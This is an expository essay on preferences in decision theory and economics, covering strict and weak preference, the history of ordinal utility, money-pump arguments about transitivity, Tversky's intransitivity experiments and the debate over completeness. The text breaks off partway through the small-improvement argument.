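# Preferences in Decision Theory and Economics: Axioms, Representations and Interpretation

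## What it means to prefer one thing to another

A preference is a comparative attitude in which an agent ranks one option above another. The agent is usually a person, though it may be a household or a committee. Decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to, starts from preferences, and so does most of modern economics. Both fields assume that an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, and from those assumptions they derive "utility", an assignment of numbers to options that reproduces the ranking. Nineteenth-century economists started instead from utility, which they understood as a quantity of pleasure, and held that people preferred whatever gave them more of it.

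One example can illustrate most of the definitions. Ana can get to work by bicycle, tram or bus. On a dry morning she would rather cycle than take the tram, and she considers the tram and the bus equally good.

### Preference, desire, value judgement and choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, and each word in that phrase distinguishes preferences from a related concept.

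A preference differs from a desire because it is comparative. Ana can want to cycle without comparing cycling with anything. On a freezing morning she may want none of her three options and still prefer the tram to the bicycle. On a fine morning she may want to cycle and also want to sit on the tram with a novel, and someone who knows only that she has both desires cannot tell which option she prefers. Inferring her preference from the strengths of the two desires would require a way to measure them, and economists searched for decades without finding one that satisfied them.

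A preference also belongs to someone. "Cycling is better than taking the tram" can be an impersonal claim, perhaps about the city's air, and Ana can accept it and still prefer the tram. Logicians write both kinds of ranking with the same symbols because, as far as anyone can tell, "better than" has the same formal structure whether it describes a person's wishes or an objective fact about value. A reader therefore cannot tell from a formula alone which kind of ranking it describes.

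Preferring one thing to another is different from choosing it. A choice is an act, made at a particular moment from the available options, but a person can have a preference without acting on it. Ana prefers her bicycle to the tram even while she is asleep, and she still prefers it the day after a thief takes it, when she rides the tram. People also have preferences about things they cannot choose. Ana prefers dry mornings to wet ones, and people prefer one lottery prize to another although they can't choose which prize they win. A person can also make a choice without a strict preference. If the bicycle has a flat tyre and Ana is indifferent between the tram and the bus, she still has to take one of them.

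Ordinary speech does not distinguish preferring an option from liking it, choosing it or thinking it better. Hausman (2012) points out in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons* that a waiter who asks "Which would you like?" means "Which would you prefer?" People also ask about preferences by asking which option someone would choose or thinks better. Hausman identifies four main concepts of preference underlying such talk.

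"Prefer" can also mean either prefer in one respect or prefer overall, and the difference matters for economics. Cycling gives Ana exercise and the tram gives her time to read, so she could say that she prefers the bicycle in one respect and the tram in another. Philosophers call these partial preferences. Her total preference is her ranking when she takes into account everything she cares about. Hausman holds that economists always mean total preferences, but some economists, following Kelvin Lancaster's work in the 1960s, also say that consumers have preferences over the separate characteristics of goods.

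### Strict preference, indifference and weak preference

The formal treatment begins with a fixed set of options, normally mutually exclusive ones. Ana's three options are mutually exclusive as long as she uses only one of them on a given morning. If she bought a folding bicycle that she could carry onto the tram, "bicycle" and "tram" would overlap, and she would have to replace those two options with bicycle alone, tram alone, and both.

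A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers A to B, that is, ranks A above B. A ~ B means that the agent is indifferent between them. A ≽ B means that the agent weakly prefers A to B, that is, ranks A at least as high as B. For Ana, bicycle ≻ tram and tram ~ bus, so bicycle ≽ tram and tram ≽ bus also hold.

Indifference here means ranking two options exactly equal, so any slight improvement to either one breaks the tie. If the tram fare falls by ten cents and Ana now prefers the tram to the bus, she may have been indifferent before. If she still has no ranking of the two, she was not indifferent but had a preferential gap, meaning that she had no ranking of them to begin with.

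Most authors take weak preference as the basic notion, for convenience, and define the other two from it:

- A ≻ B if and only if A ≽ B and not B ≽ A.
- A ~ B if and only if A ≽ B and B ≽ A.

Two yes-or-no questions thus fix how any pair of options stands.

| Is A ≽ B true? | Is B ≽ A true? | How the agent ranks the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for A |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for B |
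| Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| No | No | No ranking (a preferential gap) |

Philosophers usually treat a few properties of strict preference and indifference as part of what the words mean. Strict preference is asymmetric, so if Ana prefers the bicycle to the tram, she does not also prefer the tram to the bicycle. Indifference is symmetric (if she is indifferent between the tram and the bus, she is indifferent between the bus and the tram) and reflexive (she is indifferent between the tram and itself). Nobody can both prefer one option to another and be indifferent between them.

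Nearly all of this follows from the two definitions. Strict preference is asymmetric because A ≻ B requires B ≽ A to be false, while B ≻ A requires it to be true. Indifference is symmetric because "A ≽ B and B ≽ A" means the same thing in either order. Strict preference and indifference exclude each other because indifference requires both weak preferences to hold, while strict preference requires one of them to be false. The exception is the reflexivity of indifference, which holds only if every option is at least as good as itself. That is hard to deny, but it does not follow from the definitions.

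Two further conditions do most of the work in economics:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent weakly prefers at least one to the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers A to B and B to C, then the agent weakly prefers A to C.

Completeness rules out the last row of the table. It also implies reflexivity, because it applies when an option is compared with itself. Transitivity implies that if Ana has bicycle ≽ tram and tram ≽ bus, she also has bicycle ≽ bus. Preferences that satisfy both conditions form a weak ordering, a single list from best to worst with ties allowed. Both conditions are much more contentious than asymmetry, and sensible people seem to violate them in some well-known cases.

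### What agents rank

The options so far have been ways of getting to work, but the preference relation applies to almost anything, and different theories apply it to different objects.

- Bundles of goods are the standard objects in consumer economics. A bundle is a list of quantities, such as three loaves and two litres of milk, which economists write as a vector.
- A lottery yields outcomes with stated probabilities. A tram that arrives on time nine days in ten and twenty minutes late on the tenth is a lottery in this sense.
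- An act has results that depend on facts outside the agent's control, often with no stated probabilities. Leaving the umbrella at home is an act whose result depends on the weather.
- Propositions are what most philosophers choose. Ana can prefer that the city build a cycle lane to its widening the road, whether or not she has any influence over either.

Bundles of goods are difficult to treat as the objects of preference because people value goods as a means to some result. Whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm, build a shelter or carve a sculpture. Lancaster, and later Gary Becker and Robert Michael, tried to solve this problem with "household production functions", which describe how a household turns goods into the things it wants. These functions are very difficult to determine in practice, and the Stanford Encyclopedia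 of Philosophy reports that many authors find it simpler to treat preferences as rankings of states of the world described by sentences.

### From quantities of pleasure to rankings

The word "utility" at first meant roughly usefulness. The encyclopedia article *Utility* traces it to Ferdinando Galiani, who in 1750 defined it as a thing's capacity "to procure us felicity", and to Jeremy Bentham, who meant by it an object's tendency to produce benefit. In the 1870s Carl Menger, William Stanley Jevons and Léon Walras built on the idea a theory of prices in which the value of a good depends on its marginal utility, the extra utility from one more unit. Jevons wrote utility as a mathematical function of the quantity consumed, although *History of consumer demand theory 1871-1971* (Moscati 2005) reports that he admitted nobody could measure it. Preference had little independent role in this theory,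 because preferring X to Y just meant getting more utility from X.

Supporters of this theory knew it was psychological. In *The road not taken*, Bruni and Sugden (2007) stress that neoclassical economics in this period rested on theoretical and experimental psychology, much as behavioural economics does now. Francis Edgeworth, borrowing from the psychologist Gustav Fechner, proposed measuring pleasure in just perceivable increments and treating all such increments as equal.

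In his doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Investigations in the Theory of Value and Prices* (1892), the American economist Irving Fisher called the "foisting of Psychology on Economics" both "inappropriate and vicious". He observed that a physicist would be wrong to define the unit of force as the smallest muscular sensation a person can feel. Fisher instead offered a single postulate, "Each individual acts as he desires", and left it to psychologists to determine whether pleasure, duty or fear lies behind the desire. He then defined utility from preference. Two pounds of sugar have the same utility for someone as ten yards of calico if that person has no desire for the one to the exclusion of the other, and the sugar has more utility if the person prefers it. Although Fisher uses the word "desire", desiring one thing to the exclusion of another involves comparing them, so it is closer to preference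 than to simple wanting.

By the end of the thesis, Fisher had removed from utility almost everything that made it resemble pleasure. He argued that economists can explain prices without comparing one person's utility with another's, or the same person's marginal utilities at different levels of consumption. Total utility might not exist as a quantity, and even if it did, its zero point would be arbitrary, so no fact about markets would count against the claim that life contains more disutility than utility. He still proposed a way to measure utility from people's economic choices, but acknowledged that it worked only if the utility of each good was independent of how much the person had of the others.

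Vilfredo Pareto went further after 1900. *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (Hicks and Allen, 1934) restates his central argument in words. Given a utility function, one can work out a person's scale of preferences, because the person prefers whatever has the higher number. But many different functions yield the same scale, so one cannot work back from the scale to a single function. Five positions, each preferred to the one before, might be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or equally 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, and one could not tell from the person's behaviour that any one series was more correct than the others.

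Series of numbers that give the same order can have different gaps between the numbers. In the series 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 every step is the same size. In the series of squares, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, the steps grow, and in 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 they alternate between one and two. So the claim that each further unit of a good brings less utility than the last, which earlier economists had treated as a law, is true or false depending on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Economists call this conception "ordinal" because only the order has meaning. In the older "cardinal" conception, the sizes of the differences mattered too. Pareto himself did not fully absorb the point. Moscati finds him still appealing to diminishing marginal utility in work that was meant to do without it.

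Hicks and Allen replaced marginal utility with the marginal rate of substitution, the quantity of one good that would just compensate a person for losing a marginal unit of another. Suppose that someone with plenty of apples gives up one and needs one pear to be exactly as well off as before, and that after this swap they need two pears to make up for the next apple. The rate has risen from one to two. Hicks and Allen assumed that it generally rises as a person substitutes one good for another, and this assumption replaced the law of diminishing marginal utility. If an apple sells for the price of two pears, the person stops trading when one apple is worth exactly two pears to them. None of this requires knowing how much utility an apple yields. Hicks and Allen avoided even the phrase "ratio of marginal utilities", which is the same quantity, because the two utilities "have an almost irresistible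 tendency to wander apart".

Historians disagree about how much psychology this left in the theory. Moscati classes the 1934 paper as behaviourist because it tried to build the theory on a rate that one could in principle observe. He adds that the attempt fell short, since the paper had no basis free of psychology for assuming that the rate always rises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, the economists of the 1930s rejected pleasure but still treated preferences as genuine mental evaluations. The wording of the definition favours the encyclopedia's reading. Compensation leaves a person "exactly as well off as before" in that person's own judgement, and it is hard to see what this could mean for someone who evaluated nothing.

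In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis". He derived most of the theory of consumer demand from a consistency condition on choices alone. Many later readers thought he was trying to define preference by choice and so remove the mind from economics. That may overstate what he wanted. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviews his papers from those years and concludes that he supported ordinal utility from about the middle of 1938, and that the familiar picture of him as a young behaviourist is misleading. Economists have mostly not followed the radical version of the programme.

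By the early 1950s the subject had taken its present form. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and then Kenneth Arrow, treated preference as a relation between two options that obeys stated axioms, chiefly completeness and transitivity. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also brought back a utility with meaningful differences, but they constructed it from preferences between lotteries, not from amounts of pleasure. Samuelson and Hendrik Houthakker established that, with a stronger consistency condition, the theory that starts from choices places exactly the same restrictions on consumer demand as the one that starts from an ordinal ranking, so data on what people buy cannot show which starting point is right.

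Two questions remain. The first is which axioms a preference relation should satisfy, and whether a person who violates completeness or transitivity is making a mistake. The second is what the relation describes, if not pleasure. It could be a pattern in what people choose, a judgement in their minds, or something else. Hausman argues that preferences are total comparative evaluations. Erik Angner disputes this in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) and argues that economics does not need an explicit definition of preference.

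## Transitivity and preferences that run in a circle

Philosophers have argued about transitivity more than about any other logical property of preferences, partly because the word covers several conditions. A counterexample to one of them may not refute the others.

Economists usually assume transitivity of weak preference, which has three important consequences:

- Transitivity of strict preference: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C.
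- Transitivity of indifference: if A ~ B and B ~ C, then A ~ C.
- Acyclicity: strict preferences never run in a circle, as they would in A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A or in any longer chain that returns to its start.

The first of these has a short proof. Suppose Ana comes to prefer the tram to the bus and still prefers the bicycle to the tram. Weak preference is transitive, so bicycle ≽ bus. If bus ≽ bicycle also held, then bus ≽ tram would too, because bicycle ≽ tram. But that contradicts her preference for the tram over the bus, so she strictly prefers the bicycle to the bus.

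Acyclicity is weaker than transitivity of strict preference. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C but is indifferent between A and C violates transitivity of strict preference, though their preferences don't run in a circle. A person can also satisfy both conditions while violating transitivity of indifference, as in the best-known counterexample to it.

### Coffee, pain and Christmas ornaments

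A drinker who likes coffee unsweetened is offered a thousand cups. The first has no sugar, and each cup after it has one more grain than the last, up to 999 grains. The drinker can't taste the difference one grain makes, and so is indifferent between each cup and its neighbour. If indifference were transitive, the drinker would also be indifferent between the first cup and the thousandth, but the drinker clearly prefers the first. These preferences violate transitivity of indifference, and therefore transitivity of weak preference, but they contain no circle of strict preferences. A utility function with a threshold of discrimination can describe them quite well.

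Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, defended transitivity of indifference against cases in which neighbouring cups differ by only a grain of sugar. They argued that someone who really regards neighbouring cups as equal will swap each for the next, and so end up trading the best cup for the worst. They added that transitivity requires only that a person who values the first cup above the last accept that at least one pair of neighbouring cups differs in value, even if the person can't taste a single grain or tell which pair it is.

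That is a good answer for people who care about something besides taste. It is less convincing for a drinker who cares only about taste, because two cups that taste the same seem equal in the only respect that matters. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an indirect way to tell such cups apart. Suppose a cup with one lump tastes different from a cup with three, but a cup with two lumps tastes the same as the cup with three. The drinker can then tell the one-lump and two-lump cups apart by comparing each with the three-lump cup. This works if the drinker's palate has a sharp threshold, though real palates are probably more erratic.

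In 1990 the philosopher Warren Quinn described a case that produces a circle of strict preferences. A man wears a medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and he can't feel the difference between any two adjacent settings. Each week he may try out the settings freely, after which the dial returns to where it was. He can then leave it there or get $10,000 for advancing it by one setting, but he may never turn it back. Each advance looks worth taking, since it brings money and no increase in pain he can feel. But at setting 1,000 he would be in such pain that he would gladly return all $10 million to be back at 0.

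So he prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. This resembles the coffee case, except that the money breaks every tie. Health can break the ties in the coffee case too. Gustafsson's drinker has a sweet tooth but wants to cut down on sugar, so takes the cup with less sugar whenever two cups taste the same. This drinker prefers one lump to two and two to three, but prefers three to one because the difference in taste between three lumps and one is noticeable.

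George Schumm (1987) describes three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding one red, one green and one blue ball. An agent prefers box 1 to box 2 because box 1 has the more attractive red ball and the other colours are equally good. The agent prefers box 2 to box 3 only because of the green ball, and box 3 to box 1 only because of the blue ball. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as a counterexample to transitivity of strict preference. The preferences also violate acyclicity because they run in a circle.

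But the example assumes that the agent's indifference is already intransitive within each colour. For instance, the agent prefers the red ball in box 1 to the one in box 2, but finds the red ball in box 3 exactly as attractive as either. Someone who ranked the balls of each colour transitively could not have these preferences, so Schumm's case gives no independent reason to doubt transitivity of strict preference. It shows how failures to discriminate in several respects can combine to make preferences circular.

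Preferences can also run in a circle when a person notices every difference between the options. Suppose someone compares flats on rent, light and quiet, and prefers whichever is better on at least two of the three.

| | Rent | Light | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat 1 | Best | Middle | Worst |
| Flat 2 | Middle | Worst | Best |
| Flat 3 | Worst | Best | Middle |

Flat 1 beats flat 2 on rent and light, flat 2 beats flat 3 on rent and quiet, and flat 3 beats flat 1 on light and quiet. The ranking on each criterion is transitive, so the circle comes entirely from the rule for combining the rankings. Many people compare things in roughly this way, though one can criticise the rule for ignoring how much better one flat is than another.

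### The dean and the three contracts

The most famous argument that circular preferences are irrational is the money pump. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, who credited the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation, illustrated it with a Mr. S., whose department head offers him three jobs. He prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), because the higher rank outweighs a small difference in salary. He prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C) for the same reason. But he prefers C to A, because the extra $1,000 outweighs rank.

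In the original, the department head charges him $25 for each change of job. Gustafsson retells the story with a dean who has three contracts on his desk and charges $20:

1. The candidate holds contract A. He prefers C, so he pays the dean $20 to exchange A for C.
2. He prefers B to C, so he pays another $20 for B.
3. He prefers A to B, so he pays a further $20 for A.

Mr. S. now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can begin again. The 1955 paper may not have meant the story as a proof that he pays for nothing. Its main complaint was that he cannot make a rational choice among the three jobs at all. Later writers used the exploitation as the argument. The amount doesn't matter, since paying even a cent for what one could have kept for free would show that something had gone wrong.

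The argument rests on several premises:

- The agent will pay something for each preferred swap. If he prefers A to B, there is some slightly worse version of A, such as A minus a small fee, that he still prefers to B.
- His preferences stay fixed while the offers are made.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free.
- Preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into such a mistake in any possible situation, however unlikely.

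A person who refuses on principle to pay for swaps is immune to the money pump. But if that person prefers A to B and yet would not give up a cent to get A instead of B, it is hard to see what the preference amounts to. The argument assumes that the agent will pay for swaps, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this requires two things: the agent must be able to combine the options with money, and must be willing to pay whatever has happened in earlier trades. The second condition may fail, since a candidate who has already lost $40 may be unwilling to pay another $20.

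Several critics have attacked the assumption of fixed preferences. People change their minds, and Mr. S. might well stop wanting C once he saw what the department head was doing. Gustafsson accepts that changing one's mind can be rational, but denies that this defends circular preferences, because if Mr. S. must give them up to avoid losing money, the argument against them has succeeded.

The last premise answers the objection that no such dean exists. On this view, preferences that would lead to trouble only in strange circumstances are still irrational, and a person who has them but avoids trouble is merely lucky.

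### Agents who look ahead

The candidate in the story treats each offer as if it were the last, which philosophers call myopic choice. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a sensible person would foresee the later offers. Gustafsson (2024), in *The Foresight Response to Money Pumps Refuted in Words of One Syllable*, sets out the objection for a simplified pump in which the agent can swap A for C and then C for B for free, but must pay a small fee to swap B back for A.

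An agent who knows the whole series of offers can reason backwards from the end. If he held B, he would pay the fee to get A, so accepting B means ending up with A minus the fee. He prefers C to that, so he would refuse to swap C for B. Accepting C at the start therefore means keeping C, and since he prefers C to A, he makes the first trade and stops. He ends up with C and has paid nothing, so the money pump fails even though his preferences still run in a circle.

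In 2000, Wlodek Rabinowicz answered Schick with a money pump that works on agents who reason backwards. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) presents a better one, in which the request for money comes first. The candidate again starts with the full professorship and knows all the offers in advance.

| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
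| 1. Pay a small fee to end the trading | He keeps A, less the fee | He gets offer 2 |
| 2. Swap A for B | He ends with B | He gets offer 3 |
| 3. Swap A for C | He ends with C | He keeps A |

At offer 3 he would take C, because he prefers it to A. Refusing offer 2 therefore means ending up with C, and since he prefers B to C, he would take B at offer 2. Refusing offer 1 therefore means ending up with B, and since he prefers A minus the fee to B, he pays the fee at offer 1. Foresight now leads him to pay for A, which he could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

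Rabinowicz's earlier pump worked only if the agent trusted himself to choose rationally even at points he could reach only by choosing irrationally, and that much self-confidence is hard to require of anyone. In the newer pump, the rational choice ends the series at once, so the agent needs to trust his rationality only at points he could reach without a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show by contradiction that refusing the first offer would be a mistake. If adding a penny to every option would not change the agent's preferences, a longer series of offers can raise the fee he pays at the start to more than $1,000,000.

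The two designs exploit different kinds of agent. A myopic agent would escape the newer pump. He would refuse to pay because he prefers A to A minus the fee, refuse B because he prefers A, and then swap A for C free of charge. Gustafsson's *A Universal Money Pump for the Myopic, Naive, and Minimally Sophisticated* (*Mind*, April 2025) addresses all these kinds of agent together. "Naive" agents choose an attractive plan without asking whether they will carry it out, and "sophisticated" ones reason backwards. Futility Closet's *Express* (2025) reproduces the article's drawing of a tiny impossible staircase, in which A looks higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

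### Sticking to a plan

The candidate can also escape the newer pump by deciding at the start to refuse every offer, and then doing so. The candidate then keeps A and pays nothing. Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. Quinn similarly recommended that the man with the dial pick an acceptable setting in advance and stop there.

The difficulty comes at offer 3, when the candidate has refused twice, holds A, and can swap it for C, which he prefers. Gustafsson asks what is supposed to stop him from swapping, and finds six different answers in the literature.

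The candidate might act against his preference. Gustafsson considers this irrational, because the preference is supposed to take into account everything the candidate cares about, including any value he sees in keeping to plans. Making the plan might instead change his preferences so that he now ranks A above C, in which case they no longer run in a circle. Or making the plan might leave him unable to deviate from it. That does not seem to match the experience of planning, and if someone could bind himself like this, doing so would be an option at the start that the original problem did not include. The dean could also make this option unattractive by penalizing it.

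A fourth proposal is that the candidate has a second-order preference for being steadfast. Gustafsson replies that any such preference belongs in the candidate's overall ranking. In a more promising version, the candidate cares about how he came to hold a contract as well as which contract it is. He might prefer "A, having kept to my plan" to "C, having broken it", or prefer B to "A minus the fee, having been exploited". Gustafsson argues that it is irrational to care about these things for their own sake. Once the candidate can no longer keep A for free, the lost opportunity is a sunk cost, like the price of a non-refundable theatre ticket. The last proposal is that agents follow their plans unless they prefer not to. This would not keep the candidate to his plan, because at offer 3 he prefers to deviate.

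The sunk-cost reply is the weakest of these. Many people seem to care about keeping to their decisions, and it isn't obvious that they are confused. Gustafsson admits that he can forbid this only by restricting what a rational person may care about, which a purely formal decision theory would not do.

The money pump argument also depends on the assumption that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still bring about from that point on. Defenders of resolute choice judge the whole course of action instead, and point out that an agent who refuses all three offers does better, by the agent's own ranking, than one who pays. Anyone who judges choices this way is unlikely to be persuaded by the money pump, but has to accept that a rational person will sometimes turn down an option that, at the moment of choice, they prefer overall.

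### From circles to the rest of transitivity

All these pumps need a circle of strict preferences, so they do not apply to the original coffee drinker. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, stresses that even a fully successful pump would not count against the other kinds of intransitivity. He thinks the most interesting attempt to fill this gap is Gustafsson's (2010), which uses lotteries to turn the other violations into circles.

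Suppose someone sweetening a drink prefers three lumps of sugar to one but is indifferent between one and two, and between two and three. This person is offered three gambles whose results depend on which of three events occurs.

| | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Gamble 2 | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Gamble 3 | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

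Gamble 1 gives a better cup than gamble 2 if event 1 occurs, and an equally good one otherwise. The drinker should therefore prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, according to a plausible principle called dominance: prefer a gamble that is at least as good in every event and better in some event that might happen. By the same reasoning, the drinker should prefer gamble 2 to gamble 3 because of event 3, and gamble 3 to gamble 1 because of event 2. A drinker who follows dominance therefore has strict preferences that run in a circle, so the pump can start.

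This argument is clever, but the drinker could reject dominance here and treat the gambles as equally good. If the three events are equally likely, every gamble gives the same one-in-three chance of each cup, so it seems odd to pay to exchange one for another. Someone with transitive preferences never faces this conflict, because for them dominance never favours one of two gambles with identical chances. The lotteries therefore count against intransitive indifference, because anyone who has it must give up one attractive principle or another. Gustafsson's full argument for transitivity also assumes that rational agents have no preferential gaps, which he defends with a separate money pump.

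### What "prefer" means, and what preferences are for

Donald Davidson returned to the subject in 1976 with a different defence of transitivity that doesn't rely on exploitation. He compared preferring with being longer than. If length were not transitive, he asked, what would it mean to measure it with a number? We interpret "longer than" so that it is transitive, and he thought we must do the same with "preferred to".

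The comparison is strongest for someone whose preferences are chaotic. If a person picked A over B, B over C and C over A at every turn and could give no reasons, one might well doubt that the person was ranking anything. But each of Mr. S.'s three comparisons makes sense, and the sentence "he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one" seems intelligible. Numerical representation does not settle the question either, because economists can represent some intransitive preferences by using thresholds. Making transitivity part of the meaning of "prefer" would also imply, awkwardly, that Mr. S. has no such preferences to be mistaken about, and that nobody could fail to follow transitivity as advice.

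The other defence is that preferences exist to guide choice, and circular preferences cannot do this. Davidson and colleagues made this their main point in 1955. They defined a rational choice as choosing an option to which the agent prefers no other. Whichever job Mr. S. takes, he prefers another, so he has no rational choice. Gustafsson revived the argument in 2013 because it requires no series of trades, so the agent cannot use foresight or resolve to escape it.

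Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, objects that the argument relies on an undefended assumption that Mr. S. ranks the jobs the same way when all three are on offer as when he compares them two at a time. He might prefer C to A when those are the only options, but not when B is also available. Then he could choose A and be content with it. Levy concludes that a person whose pairwise preferences run in a circle can still choose satisfactorily among all three.

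That is possible, but preferences between pairs are useful partly because they carry over to larger menus, and anyone who gives up this link needs another explanation of how people choose from three options. Some rules for such choices can still draw a little guidance from circular preferences. One rule excludes an option X if some available option Y is preferred both to X and to everything X is preferred to. Given Mr. S.'s circle, this rule permits all three jobs but excludes the full professorship minus a fee, because the full professorship without the fee is preferred to it and to everything it is preferred to.

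Even if the argument from guidance succeeds, it supports only acyclicity. An agent whose preferences contain no cycles can always find an option on a finite menu to which no other option is preferred. If the agent starts with any option and keeps moving to a preferred one, the process must stop, because it can never return to an earlier option. The coffee drinker can always find such an option too, despite having intransitive indifferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two further objections. People have preferences between lottery prizes even though these preferences guide no choice, and nobody considers indifference irrational even though it doesn't guide choice either.

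### Do people really choose in circles?

Davidson and colleagues thought this was difficult to answer by experiment because choices happen one after another. A person who picks A over B, then B over C, then C over A may have had a transitive ranking at each moment and changed it between choices. They preferred to treat choices as evidence of a lasting disposition.

Amos Tversky reported the classic experiment in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles, and from each one to the next the prize fell by 25 cents while the chance of winning rose by one twenty-fourth.

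| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Tversky printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chances as shaded parts of a disc, where a difference of one twenty-fourth is hard to see. He expected people to go by the prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, and by the chance of winning when comparing a with e. From eighteen students he selected eight whose choices in a first session pointed this way, then showed them each pair twenty times. Most of the eight tended to choose as he predicted, and such choices form a circle much like that of Mr. S. Because he selected these students for their earlier choices, the result is little evidence of how common such circles are.

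The students did not choose the same gamble every time, so Tversky counted a gamble as preferred if a student chose it more than half the time. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that this rule can make transitive preferences look circular. Suppose a person's ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C a third of the time, B ≻ C ≻ A a third of the time and C ≻ A ≻ B the rest. Every ranking is transitive, but the person will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time, so the majority choices run in a circle.

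Regenwetter and his co-authors proposed a stricter test. If someone always has some transitive ranking, however often it changes, then the probability of choosing A over B, plus that of choosing B over C, minus that of choosing A over C, cannot exceed 1. A circle of two-thirds majorities just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, but a circle of three-quarters majorities fails, since the total is 1.25. When they reanalysed data from more than twenty studies of people and animals, they found many of the supposed circles compatible with transitive preferences that vary.

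Whatever their preferences, people do not seem to let anyone money-pump them for long. Gustafsson cites a 2016 paper by Hal Arkes and colleagues for this finding and does not think it threatens his argument. He would worry more if otherwise rational people kept paying. In his view, those who revise their preferences to stop the losses have learned the lesson of the money pump.

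## Completeness and options that cannot be ranked

Completeness requires an agent to weakly prefer at least one option to the other in every pair. Some of the founders of decision theory doubted it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern conceded that it might be more realistic to allow for a person who can neither say which of two things he prefers nor call them equally desirable. In 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, because he found it hard to accept even as an ideal. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, quote both remarks and add a medical example. One treatment is expected to give a patient 20 more years at 70 per cent quality of life, and another 15 more years at 90 per cent. Multiplying years by quality gives 14 for the first treatment and 13.5 for the second, but a patient who doesn't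 know how to weigh years against health has no reason to rank the treatments this way.

She will have to take one treatment or the other, but that doesn't show that she ranks them.

### Telling a gap from a tie

Slightly improving one option distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, as the cheaper tram fare did for Ana. If the doctors tell the patient that the longer life would last a week longer than they thought, she will probably still prefer neither option. In that case she was not indifferent before, because an indifferent person would now prefer the longer life.

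Without a test for telling gaps from ties, the distinction would have no practical content. Gustafsson points out that relabelling every tie as a gap in an agent's complete preferences would make the agent no easier to exploit. He therefore stipulates that a gap must remain after at least some slight worsening of one option, and treats any pair that fails this condition as a tie.

Karni and Vierø distinguish indifference from incomparability by comparing the two options with every other option. An agent is indifferent between two options if exactly the same options are preferred to both. If the agent prefers neither to the other, but prefers some third option to only one of them, the agent cannot compare them. Twenty years and a week is such a third option, because the agent prefers it to twenty years but not to the fifteen healthier years.

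They also measure the size of gaps in preferences. Suppose someone prefers a gamble to any sure sum below $40, prefers any sure sum above $55 to the gamble, and has no preference between the gamble and the sums in between. The gap is $15 wide, whereas a person with complete preferences would find exactly one sum as good as the gamble. In their model of an investor, wider gaps make the investor's holdings harder to predict and slower to respond to price changes.

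### Gaps that thought can close, and gaps that it can't

Some gaps in a person's preferences can be resolved in only one way. Ana knows both cafés beside her office and has never compared them, but she would prefer a particular one as soon as someone asked. Gustafsson thinks completeness is not very demanding in such cases. On his account, a preference is a disposition to arrive at a ranking if one compares the options, much as a calculator can add any two numbers without storing all the sums. Ana already has this disposition, so on his account her preferences have no gap here.

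Other gaps can be resolved in several ways. A student torn between history and chemistry might come to prefer either after more thought, and her present attitudes don't determine which. Some gaps seem impossible to resolve. A parent who must rank the deaths of two children may be unable or unwilling to do so, however long they think.

The obstacle in the parent's case is not logical, because transitive preferences with gaps can always be extended to a complete ranking that preserves every existing strict preference. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), many decision theorists think rationality requires only that some coherent ranking of this kind exist, a position it credits to Steele and Stefánsson (2020). The student meets that requirement without deciding anything.

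### The small-improvement argument

The usual example against completeness comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who in 1986 compared a successful career in law with a successful career as a clarinettist. Leonard Savage had already remarked in 1954 that a small improvement to one option could test whether two options are really tied. Ronald de Sousa turned this test into an argument against completeness in 1974, using the example of a woman whose virtue someone tries to buy. She has no preference between keeping her virtue and taking $1,000, and she still has none when the offer rises to $1,500.

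Suppose Leo could have either of Raz's careers. "Law-plus" is the same legal career with an extra $1,000 in salary.

1. Leo does not prefer law to the clarinet, and he does not prefer the clarinet to law.
2. He prefers law-plus to law.
3. He does not prefer law-plus to the clarinet.
4. If A ≻ B and B ~ C, then A ≻ C.
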